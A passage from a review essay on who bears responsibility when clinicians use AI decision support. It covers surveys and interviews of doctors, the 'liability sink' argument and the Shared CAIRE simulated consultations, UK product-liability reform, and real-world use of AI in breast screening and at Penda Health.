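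Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, report a case in which this difference caused a dispute. They interviewed 22 people, mostly radiology staff in the United States and Britain. A British radiologist had heard of a case in which the AI flagged a brain haemorrhage on a scan but the reviewing radiologist found none. The treating physician saw both results and insisted that the radiologist call a neuroradiologist at another hospital, in the middle of the night, to confirm that there was no bleed. The radiologist had treated the AI's finding as a draft and rejected it, while the physician gave it enough weight to challenge a specialist. This was close to Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, except that the physician invoked it, rather than the radiologist who had read the scan.

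Clinicians' seniority alone explains little about how they rank an AI. In the sepsis study, both participants who accepted part of every recommendation were attending physicians, and two of the seven who ignored the AI were not. A more likely explanation is that clinicians rank an AI higher when they can't check its output themselves. Some of Health Education England's interviewees suggested treating AI output like a report from an outside specialist, such as a pathologist, who has expertise the clinician lacks but knows only part of the patient's story. Users of any seniority could then ask what information the AI lacked, although a novice may not recognise which missing facts matter.

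A senior oncology nurse in Jordan would trust an AI if the hospital had verified it, since "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." Once a doctor adopts an AI's recommendation, it also carries the doctor's rank. An intensive care nurse said that "nurses carry risk but not authority" and could hardly object that the AI might be wrong if a doctor gave an order based on its advice.

### What clinicians expect after an error

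The Jordanian cardiologist expected that if a doctor overruled the AI and the patient came to harm, people would ask why. The cardiologist also expected doctors to bear the responsibility, as the professionals, if they followed the AI and it was wrong.

Evidence from elsewhere supports the first fear more than the second. In the experiments on blame, American participants were more lenient toward doctors who agreed with the AI than toward those who overruled it. The Shenzhen hospital holds clinicians liable for overriding a correct recommendation, but when both the clinician and the AI were wrong, a review determines how liability is shared among those involved, according to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*. A doctor who follows bad advice must still be able to justify doing so, but may not have to bear the liability alone.

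None of the participants in Jordan knew of a Jordanian law on clinical AI. Many said that without clear rules they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended, much as Price and colleagues had predicted American doctors would. But some were imagining future tools and might act differently with an AI they used every day.

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 people at one NHS trust in England. Twenty-eight thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share responsibility, so at least 11 people held both views. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for bad advice would fall on the developers. Another said that if the AI recommended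 an invasive test that proved unnecessary, "patients might blame me, not the system."

An administrator there said the hospital logged every AI recommendation and whether staff followed it, and investigated both the software and its users if errors recurred. However, staff were concerned that the trust did not use these logs when it investigated serious incidents.

The study provides less evidence about doctors than its size suggests. Twelve participants were developers or administrators, and only six of the 28 clinicians were doctors. Some participants spoke in focus groups that mixed junior and senior staff, which may have discouraged dissent.

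*Exploring doctors’ perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* (Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, of 929 British doctors, conducted in December 2023 and January 2024 with support from the GMC. Only 30 percent said they understood who is responsible if a decision involving AI is wrong, while 51 percent said they did not. Even among doctors who used AI, only 37 percent said they understood. Of all respondents, 12 percent said they had had enough training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI.

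The follow-up interviews in the GMC's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* seem to contradict this. The 17 doctors, interviewed between August and October 2024, were confident that they understood their responsibilities and said they were responsible for every decision informed by AI. According to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, many also felt confident overriding the AI.

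The two findings can be reconciled. The interviewees had all used AI and had volunteered to talk about it. They were also discussing their own duties, whereas the survey asked who is responsible for a wrong decision. A doctor can be certain of having to justify a decision to the GMC without knowing whether the hospital or manufacturer would share the liability. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a study of British GPs published in August 2025, concludes that the GMC's advice to apply professional judgement is not enough to settle their worries about accountability.

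### Whom clinicians hold responsible

In more recent surveys, the clinician is also the party most often held responsible, but seldom the only one. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey published in September 2026, 77.4 percent of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5 percent the developer and 28.3 percent the healthcare institution. Respondents could name more than one party, and the question concerned responsibility in general, not legal liability.

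*A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, from the same month, reports that 38 percent of the junior doctors held the clinician solely responsible for harm involving AI, and another 48 percent held the clinician responsible together with the hospital, the developer or both. The remaining 14 percent named the hospital and the developer but not the clinician. Nobody blamed the developer alone. The 3 percent who named all three parties may have been a single person, because the sample was small.

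Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* (2026), nine were willing to take full responsibility for AI-related errors and four were unsure. Four others would hold developers accountable, particularly if the AI worked without human supervision. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025) found physicians divided over whether they or developers should be liable, but only four of the studies it covered had explored liability.

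Clinicians gave different reasons for accepting responsibility. A participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026) said an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI", because radiologists are supposed to check its work. This reasoning treats the AI as a junior colleague, and it is fair if the radiologist can check the work. Some of the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed instead pointed out that vendors were unwilling to take responsibility, which explains why clinicians are held responsible but doesn't justify it.

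Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) likewise said that responsibility remained with them, although they had no control over the AI's design or how it worked. One would have preferred developers to share the responsibility but doubted that they would. These physicians expected to be in the position that Lawton and colleagues call a liability sink.

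Clinicians may be less willing to accept responsibility if the AI's role changes. Interviewees who had told Ganesh and colleagues that the clinician has final responsibility became less sure when they considered more autonomous systems. Most of these studies concern image-reading tools or systems that participants had only imagined, and much of the British evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, whereas clinicians now have language models that can generate arguments for a diagnosis. The German trainees in general practice interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, published in November 2026, commonly used AI at work, and most still described it as a supportive tool that does not make the decisions.

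## Simulated consultations and the shift of blame onto clinicians

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed the problem described by the prostate cancer physicians who expected to answer for an AI they could not control. Just as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer component, a clinician who becomes a liability sink draws legal blame away from the people who designed, approved and bought the software. The same team later ran simulated consultations to find out whether clinicians would fare better if the AI had a different role.

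### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

Lawton and colleagues start from the usual way of using such software, in which an AI processes a patient's electronic records and recommends a treatment, and the clinician either accepts it or replaces it with their own decision. They expect this arrangement to become the norm in Britain because NHS England says a health professional must take the final decision. Developers can also bring a product to market faster and more cheaply if they present it as decision support.

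This arrangement narrows the clinician's work. Suppose an AI recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may know that the patient dreads injections, but can use that knowledge only to accept or reject the recommendation. In effect, the doctor's job becomes checking the AI's recommendations or relaying them to the patient.

The doctor is also poorly equipped to check the AI's recommendation. The AI may be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and a doctor who knows nothing about the training data will not suspect this. The recommendation may also make the doctor doubt their own assessment. Deciding before seeing the recommendation avoids this problem only when the doctor and the AI agree.

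If the patient is harmed, the clinician is the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer has to find and prove a defect in opaque software, which requires expensive experts. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer, which is vicariously liable, can afford to pay. A doctor who loses can ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages, but must show that the developer is also liable. The developer's contract may also exclude such claims.

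The argument is more convincing about blame than about money. Lawton and colleagues accept that the employer may ultimately pay the damages, but vicarious liability still depends on a finding that the clinician was careless. The clinician therefore becomes a liability sink if a court expects a better check than anyone in that position could have made.

Even without a court case, clinicians involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the incident often helps them to recover. Lawton and colleagues suspect that learning is harder when nobody can work out why the AI made its recommendation, and the clinician may learn only to stop using it.

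### The moral crumple zone

Lawton and colleagues build on an older idea from the study of accidents. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator only partly controlled it. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

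One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose of the aircraft when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace, or on the controls, which did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The autopilot had met its certification standard, which required only that it give the pilots a specified time to take over.

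The rule that a clinician must make the final decision can similarly shift blame onto the clinician. If everyone assumes the clinician will catch the AI's mistakes, any mistake that reaches a patient looks like the clinician's failure.

Elish also gives a medical example in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known about the error because the machine had indicated that no dose had been delivered. Patients sued the manufacturer. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the software after months of work.

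A clinician who disagrees with an AI is in a worse position than those technicians, because the disagreement is a visible warning. After a patient is harmed, anyone can ask why the clinician rejected the recommendation, or why they followed it despite their doubts.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, as she says explicitly. The concept of the liability sink extends her idea to law, where rules of evidence and the test of reasonable care can correct a first impression. But in the experiments on jurors, the AI's advice also affected how laypeople applied that test.

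### Six ways to use an AI in a consultation

The simulated consultations were part of Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a project run by researchers from the University of York and a hospital trust in Bradford. The MPS Foundation funded the project. The foundation belongs to the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and so has an interest in how courts divide liability. The results appear in the 2025 white paper by Lawton and colleagues.

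Hussain, Iacovides and Lawton (2024) say in *Development and Translation of Human-AI Interaction Models into Working Prototypes* that the usual arrangement can make care less centred on the patient. They worked with clinicians, safety experts and patient representatives to design alternatives, and compared six models, one of them without AI.

| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does | Closest role |
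|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Decides with the patient | None |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommends a treatment | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation | Junior on paper, senior in effect |
| 3. No recommendation | Shows risks and other relevant information | Decides with the patient | None, or a test result |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Shows the information and recommends a treatment | Decides with the patient | Second opinion |
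| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talks to the patient and agrees a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and sees the patient | Junior |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks to the patient, then passes on the conversation and a recommendation | Reads both, sees the patient and decides | Junior, with some second opinion |

The last column applies the three roles to the team's descriptions. In the prevalent model, the clinician checks the AI's answer as a consultant checks a trainee's, but unlike a trainee, this AI does not explain its answers. A clinician who cannot test an answer has little basis for rejecting it, yet would have to justify rejecting it if the patient came to harm. In practice, the AI therefore gains some of a senior colleague's standing.

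In Model 5, the AI is like a junior doctor who sees the patient alone and brings the plan to a consultant for a signature. Disagreeing is more awkward than that comparison suggests, because the patient has already agreed to the plan. In Model 6, the AI is more like a trainee who takes the history before the consultant arrives.

The researchers wrote three cases about whether to start insulin and three about whether to advise a caesarean section. For each decision, the AI's advice matched clinical guidance in one case and conflicted with it in another. In the third case, the right course was unclear, and the AI oversimplified the case and offered only one of the possible treatments.

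Twenty-one clinicians, from specialty trainees to consultants, each saw three patients played by actors and used a different model for each. The AI was a "Wizard of Oz" system, in which the researchers wrote all the output in advance and displayed it in a mock patient record. According to the University of York's *Doctor Says No* (2024), the clinicians learned only afterwards that the AI was not real. Another 27 clinicians then read transcripts and judged whether the care was acceptable, as expert witnesses might in a negligence case.

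### What happened in the consultations

Clinicians generally preferred Model 3, which gave them information without a recommendation. They liked having figures such as the risk of uterine rupture at hand, and could show them to the patient. Several wanted to know where the numbers came from.

The preference for Model 3 is less well established than it sounds. Lawton and colleagues don't say how many clinicians shared it, and their published percentages imply that only about ten of the 21 used that model. Most of the others were therefore comparing models without having tried Model 3.

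The prevalent model caused more discomfort. One obstetrician had a patient whose earlier caesarean at 26 weeks had left a vertical scar, which makes a vaginal birth dangerous. The AI recommended a vaginal birth anyway. The obstetrician knew about the danger but kept wondering whether they were mistaken, and expected that a panel of experts would blame them if they followed a wrong recommendation. Another obstetrician saw the same case with Model 4, which also supplied information, and did not tell the patient about the recommendation because it contradicted their clinical judgement.

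Every clinician who used Model 5 asked to see the patient instead of signing off the AI's plan. The model was meant to save consultations, but it saved none in these simulations. One clinician said they would escape liability only if the AI read the notes, talked to the patient and made the decision without any involvement from the clinician. The others apparently thought that signing off the plan made the decision theirs, and wanted to meet the patient first.

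Model 6 gave clinicians the most to read. They complained that the transcript was wordy and they had to search it for useful facts. The researchers did not time the consultations or measure workload, so the evidence on effort comes only from interviews. It suggests that figures saved clinicians from looking things up, while surprising recommendations gave them more work. One diabetes doctor said that in real life they would have taken extra time to go through the guidelines.

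That doctor also felt guilty and exposed by the disagreement, even though they still thought the AI was wrong. The white paper attributes this reaction to a consultation with Model 3, which was not supposed to recommend anything. Unless the white paper mislabelled the consultation, the doctor read the information as advice, which is easy to do when a display shows one treatment as much riskier than another.

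Lawton and colleagues contrast such reactions with the GMC-supported survey of British doctors, in which 54 percent felt confident about ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with. Doctors can feel that confidence in general and still find a particular disagreement unpleasant, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on surveys alone.

The white paper uses the term "algorithmic deference" for following an AI against one's own judgement, particularly to protect oneself from liability. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't depend on trusting the AI, since the clinician may follow advice they think is wrong.

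Some of the examples are weaker evidence of harmful deference than they appear. In a case involving a lorry driver, the researchers had made the AI agree with clinical guidance. One doctor felt under pressure from the AI to start the driver on insulin, and would have been more comfortable continuing with changes to diet and exercise. Another was bewildered by the AI's output and lost confidence. The pressure may have pushed these doctors towards better care. The white paper also doesn't report how often clinicians followed the AI when its advice conflicted with guidance, which would have been the most direct measure of harmful deference.

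### Whom everyone expected to blame

All the clinicians said they would be liable if a patient came to harm after a consultation involving AI. The researchers also asked the patient actors whom they would hold responsible, and the actors could name more than one party. They asked this after every consultation except those with Model 5, which had no patient actor.

| Model | Clinician | Patient | AI |
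|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | 67% | 33% | – |
| 2. Prevalent | 91% | 27% | 18% |
| 3. No recommendation | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 4. Recommendation with information | 62% | 23% | 38% |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The actors blamed the clinician most often in the model that gives the clinician the least information, as the liability-sink argument predicts. However, the percentages imply only 9 to 13 consultations per model, so chance could easily explain the differences. All the answers also came from just 13 actors, so one who tended to blame doctors could have affected the results for several models.

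The outside clinicians were less certain. When asked who would be responsible if the patient came to harm, they named the clinician alone in fewer than half of their answers (30 of 67). In 18 others they gave a different kind of answer, for example that it would depend on the type of harm, that an investigation would be needed, or that the hospital trust would be responsible. The clinicians in the consultations may therefore expect harsher treatment than would be recommended by their peers, whose opinions would matter most in an English court.

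The reviewers also rated only 10 percent of consultations below expectations, agreed with the outcome in 73 percent, and believed that colleagues would agree in 81 percent. A doctor can still meet the *Bolam* test when a quarter of reviewers reject the decision, if the rest represent a responsible body of opinion. But the white paper does not break these ratings down by model, and only about five of the 81 reviews concerned a consultation without AI, so the ratings can't show whether any of the AI models led to better or worse decisions.

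### What a scripted AI can and cannot test

A simulation lets researchers give clinicians bad advice on purpose. *Using simulated clinical decision-making to evaluate the benefits of AI tools* points out that testing the effect of an AI's false positives and false negatives on real patients would often be unethical. In Shared CAIRE, the researchers could make the AI recommend a dangerous vaginal birth because no real patient was at risk.

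As in the intensive care simulation, the drawback is that disagreements are artificially common. The AI gave conflicting or oversimplified advice in four of the six cases, and a hospital would soon withdraw a real system with that record. The clinicians were also using the AI for the first time. Someone who had used it for a year might have learned to ignore certain errors, or stopped noticing them.

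The study was too small to separate the effects of the model from those of the case. Six models and six cases make 36 combinations, and the clinicians completed 63 consultations, an average of fewer than two per combination. A doctor who disliked Model 2 in a case where the AI was wrong may have disliked the wrong answer more than the model.

A larger simulation could solve that problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, randomly assigned difficult cases to consultations with or without a working AI, and the people who graded the diagnoses did not know which consultations had one. It measured what physicians did, including signs that they relied on the AI too much, but not what happened to patients.

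A simulation cannot establish who would pay damages. The clinicians in Shared CAIRE could not harm a patient or be sued, so their unanimity is evidence of what doctors fear. That fear may still affect care, because it can change a doctor's decision whether or not it is justified. The white paper's title warns that clinicians will switch off burdensome AI, but the project did not observe anyone doing so in practice.

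### When the patient learns of the disagreement

The researchers also consulted a panel of five patient representatives, who described what they would think if an AI's recommendation differed from a doctor's. One said they had always had confidence in clinicians, but that if a machine then gave a different answer, "I'm going to lose confidence all round." A clinician who overrules the AI may therefore lose a patient's trust even if the decision is right.

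Several clinicians had the same worry. One said it did not feel like a great thing to tell a patient that the tool's recommendation differed from the doctor's without being sure how accurate the tool was. Another thought patients might conclude that a doctor who consulted the AI didn't know what they were doing.

The consultations could not really test this fear, because the actors mostly didn't hear about the AI. In 41 of 53 surveys, they reported that the clinician had not told them about it, although the 53 seem to include consultations in which there was no AI to mention. Most did not mind, but one wondered what else the doctor had left out. These reactions do not contradict the panel's, because the panel was imagining a disagreement it knew about, while the actors were judging doctors who had usually not mentioned the AI.

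Not telling a patient that an AI recommended a different treatment protects the patient's confidence only until something goes wrong. If the patient suffers harm and then discovers the recommendation in the record, the doctor will have to explain both the treatment decision and why they didn't disclose the AI's recommendation.

### The seven recommendations

Lawton and colleagues make seven recommendations. The most restrictive is that AI tools should give clinicians information but not recommendations. The next would lift that limit once the law on defective products is reformed so that developers share liability. The University of York's *Perceived 'burden' of AI greatest threat to uptake in healthcare, study shows* (2025) reports that the team wrote to regulators and the responsible minister to press for the changes.

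Other clinicians want the kind of advice that these recommendations would withhold. Before their experiment on emergency care for injured children, Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians, most of whom thought the system should recommend interventions as well as show probabilities and patient information. Views may differ because the decisions do. A trauma team has minutes to decide on a transfusion and little chance to discuss it with the child. Whether to have a caesarean depends partly on what the woman wants, which the AI in the simulations did not take into account.

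Withholding recommendations also leaves some problems unsolved. An AI that chooses which facts to display can leave out the important one, and without a recommendation, the clinician has no disagreement to alert them to the omission. A hospital can also turn information into a recommendation by adopting a protocol that requires a particular treatment for a particular risk score. Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals to prevent this.

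Their third recommendation is that AI companies train clinicians and tell them what a tool is for, where it was tested, what data went into it and how its thresholds work. Hospitals should give staff time to learn this. The training would help the diabetes doctor who didn't know that the AI was less accurate for some ethnic groups. It could also increase that doctor's liability, since courts consider what a defendant actually knew. A company that disclosed all its tool's weaknesses could argue that the clinician should have allowed for them. Training therefore needs to be combined with shared liability so that it doesn't shift more of the liability onto clinicians.

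The fourth recommendation is that nobody should treat an AI as a senior colleague. Policymakers and hospitals should state in writing that clinicians need not defer to it, and explain how to handle disagreements. The white paper argues that this matters most when the AI's advice is defensible but, in the clinician's view, not the best. Obvious errors are easy to reject. A doctor who overruled the AI could show a court the written policy, although it could not stop a jury from thinking that the doctor should have followed the AI's advice.

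According to the white paper, clinicians should not treat the AI as a real colleague of any rank, and should use it only within their own expertise. This limit would exclude some of the users with the most to gain, such as the junior residents in the ear experiment.

The white paper would let clinicians decide whether to tell patients about the AI, with guidance on the critical decisions for which they should always do so. Data protection law already limits this freedom. According to the white paper, the Information Commissioner's Office thinks patients should be told if a clinician approves the AI's answer without really reviewing it, because the decision is then effectively automated. Clinicians would therefore have a duty to disclose the AI if it had so much authority that nobody really reviewed its advice.

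Official opinion has since moved towards openness. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, and patients told it that they want to know when AI is used in their care. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission recommended a "proportionate approach" to informing them. A proportionate approach needn't mean announcing every risk score, but it is hard to reconcile with leaving disclosure mainly to a clinician who may have a personal reason to hide a disagreement with the AI.

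The last two recommendations are less contentious. Developers should design tools with the clinicians who will use them, and should find a balance between an unexplained answer and a transcript that clinicians don't have time to read.

### Ways to share the liability

Lawton and colleagues propose "clinician responsibility plus", in which clinicians would remain liable for careless decisions, but the people who design, produce and deploy the AI would also be liable for their part. These people are better able to prevent repeated harm, since a developer can correct an error for every hospital instead of catching it one patient at a time, as a doctor must.

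The white paper suggests using contracts until the law changes. A hospital should think carefully before buying an AI that makes recommendations unless the supplier agrees to share the loss when a clinician follows one and a patient is harmed. AI companies should publicly commit to compensating clinicians in that position.

This would help doctors who follow bad advice but could make algorithmic deference worse. If the supplier pays only when the doctor has followed its AI, a doctor who overrules the AI gives up that protection. The agreement would then reward the deference that the fourth recommendation is meant to discourage. A hospital could avoid this by promising equal support to clinicians who overrule the AI for a documented reason, although the supplier would have little incentive to share that cost.

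The 2024 article attributes another proposal to Smith and Fotheringham, under which clinicians and developers would pay into a common insurance fund. The patient could then receive compensation without a long dispute over whether the clinician or the developer caused the harm. But insurers set premiums from past claims, and very few so far involve AI. A fund that charged everyone the same would also give a careless developer little reason to improve.

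The law might instead treat the AI as a member of the clinical team and hold its developer or the hospital liable for its "conduct", as an employer is for a nurse's. A court would then have to choose a standard of care for the AI. If the developer argued that its software should not have to match a reasonable clinician, it would be admitting that the software's advice is worse than the judgment of the clinicians who use it.

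The reform closest to adoption in Britain is more conventional. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on *Product liability*. The Commission provisionally proposes that software and AI systems count as products, however the supplier delivers them. Under its proposals, where the evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the producer showed otherwise.

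These changes would also help the clinician. Suppose the developer of the diabetes tool trained it on data that left out the groups for which it works badly, and a hospital compensates a patient harmed by the tool's advice. The hospital can recover part of the money only if the developer is also liable to the patient. At present, a claim against the developer may fail because the tool does not count as a product. Under the proposals it would count as a product, and the dispute could move on to whether it was defective.

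The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act. If the NHS followed the white paper strictly, it would have to do without AI recommendations for years, even where they were better than its doctors' own decisions. The authors don't rule out that such systems could have value one day, but they don't estimate what patients might lose while waiting for the law to change.

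Regulators can take over some of the checking sooner. The MHRA's account of the commission's report describes staged authorisation, in which new AI models would first be used under close supervision. It also describes continuous monitoring after release. Monitoring across many hospitals could reveal that a tool fails patients from one ethnic group, a pattern a single doctor would be unlikely to notice.

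### Reasons to keep the clinician responsible

Patients have good reasons to want a clinician to answer for the decision. According to the MHRA, public support for AI depended on meaningful human oversight. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said patients wanted "clear accountability if things go wrong". Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine cannot answer to society. If responsibility were divided among a developer, a hospital and a doctor, each might assume one of the others had checked the advice.

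The clinician's liability also benefits patients, which the liability-sink argument tends to obscure. A harmed patient can sue one hospital without having to understand the software, and can be fairly sure that the hospital is able to pay. This may be the patient's only practical route to compensation, even though it makes claims dangerously easy from the doctor's point of view. A reform that made patients sue the developer instead could leave them worse off.

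None of this requires the clinician to bear the loss alone. A doctor can remain accountable to the patient for the decision to give insulin, while the hospital pays the compensation and recovers part of it from the developer. "Clinician responsibility plus" is compatible with this, provided patients can still bring a single claim and leave the defendants to divide the cost.

A harder objection to answer is that clinicians have always been responsible for tools they cannot inspect. One clinician in Shared CAIRE said that "you can't blame a tool for the decision you make". Lawton and colleagues themselves compare the models they prefer to machines that interpret an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, by a method the doctor cannot easily see. In focus groups reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, some participants said that clinical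 decisions made without AI are not always fully explainable either.

The objection shows that opacity alone doesn't make it unfair to hold a doctor responsible. But a doctor who doubts a machine's interpretation of an ECG can read the trace printed beside it, whereas the prevalent model in Shared CAIRE showed only a recommendation. And if the ECG machine is defective, the patient can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The Law Commission's proposals would extend that right to patients harmed by defective software, but the developer would still need to give the doctor something comparable to the trace.

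## Systems in use where the AI's role is fixed in advance

In Shared CAIRE, clinicians tried out different roles for an AI with actors playing patients. Several screening programmes and clinics have given an AI a fixed role with real patients. They can count how often its results differ from their staff's and see what happens after each disagreement. Breast screening had rules for disagreements between readers long before AI, because it already used two human readers.

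### Double reading and arbitration

Many European programmes have two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If only one reader wants to recall her, other readers or a panel make the final decision, a step the NHS calls arbitration. Some NHS centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). In Germany, a single suspicious reading leads to a conference between both readers and a head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

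An AI can therefore replace one of the readers without requiring a new procedure for disagreements. Arbitration works much like Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, but neither reader ranks above the other. The arbitrators make the decision and must justify it, whichever reader they side with.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested an AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read mammograms in routine screening. It used a paired design to compare different ways of reading the same women's mammograms (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that one radiologist and an AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled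 4 percent fewer women. Capio St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm has had an AI-supported radiologist assess its screening mammograms since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023).

MASAI, another Swedish trial, uses AI to support radiologists rather than replace one of them. According to Lund University, the AI gives each mammogram a risk score, which determines whether one or two radiologists read it, and marks suspicious areas for them. The radiologists still decide whom to recall, but if a woman with cancer gets a low score, her mammogram isn't read by a second radiologist who might have found the cancer.

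*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on interval cancers in the MASAI trial. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93, among nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to the two groups. The trial established that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, and an earlier analysis, cited by de Vries and colleagues, found a 44 percent lower workload. But MASAI compared whole workflows, so these rates don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when the radiologist dismissed an area the AI had marked.

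### How panels treated the AI's lone flags

Warren and colleagues studied the disagreements. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it. More than three years of follow-up showed which women had cancers that the original screening missed.

Replacing a reader with AI halved the number of initial readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53 percent, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations more than doubled. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the arrangement would still save about 40 percent of the reading time. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimates a saving of 32 percent.

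The table gives the share of cancers for which at least one reader wanted a recall before arbitration, and the share still recalled afterwards.

| When doctors found the cancer | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
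| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, a human and the AI together picked out more than twice as many of the later cancers as two humans did. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. After it, readings with the AI picked out 49.2 percent of all the cancers and readings without it picked out 48.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The panels overruled the AI for 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. The original screening had also missed the cancer in 80 of them. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a careful reader would have rejected its mark even though it had flagged the right woman. In 24 others, it had marked only the cancer.

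Recalling every woman either reader flagged would have avoided these losses, but it would also have sent nearly 12 percent of the women without cancer for more tests, compared with about 3 percent after arbitration. The panels spared roughly 3,900 women an unnecessary recall.

De Vries and colleagues observed live decisions in Aberdeen, where 10,889 women had the usual double reading in 2023. The AI read the same mammograms, but staff saw its result only if it flagged a woman they had already decided not to recall. It flagged 1,345 such women, about one in eight of those screened. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra reviews raised the total by about 10 percent.

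Fewer than 1 in 100 of the AI's lone flags led to a cancer diagnosis. In the earlier worked example, where 1 percent of patients had the disease and only one clinician had cleared the patient, a lone flag meant a 4 percent chance of disease. In Aberdeen, two readers, and sometimes a panel, had reviewed each case. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so the flag made staff reconsider cases they had discussed and dismissed.

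Reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63 percent of the flags. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, the reason was that comparison with an earlier mammogram showed no notable change. That is often a good reason, but three years of follow-up are not yet available. Nobody therefore knows how many of the 1,290 dismissed flags were early cancers, though the London results suggest that some were.

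A programme can reduce this extra work by reviewing fewer of the cases where the AI disagrees with the human readers. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the AI's result sent a case to the consensus meeting only if the case had the highest risk score. The score needed to reopen a decision is therefore set before anyone sees a particular woman's scan.

### A tool that checks the clinician

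At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the AI checks the clinician's work. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year in practice, see most patients. Whenever they finish an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, a tool called AI Consult sends their notes to a language model, GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may leave the decision unchanged.

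Some clinicians experience the tool as senior to them, even though on paper the clinician's view always stands. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, compares it to "having a superior". She describes seeing a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow box prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

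The first version of Penda's tool, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from that period. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of them, ignoring much good advice. The tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes in 118 cases. It made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations, more than half, appeared in the final notes.

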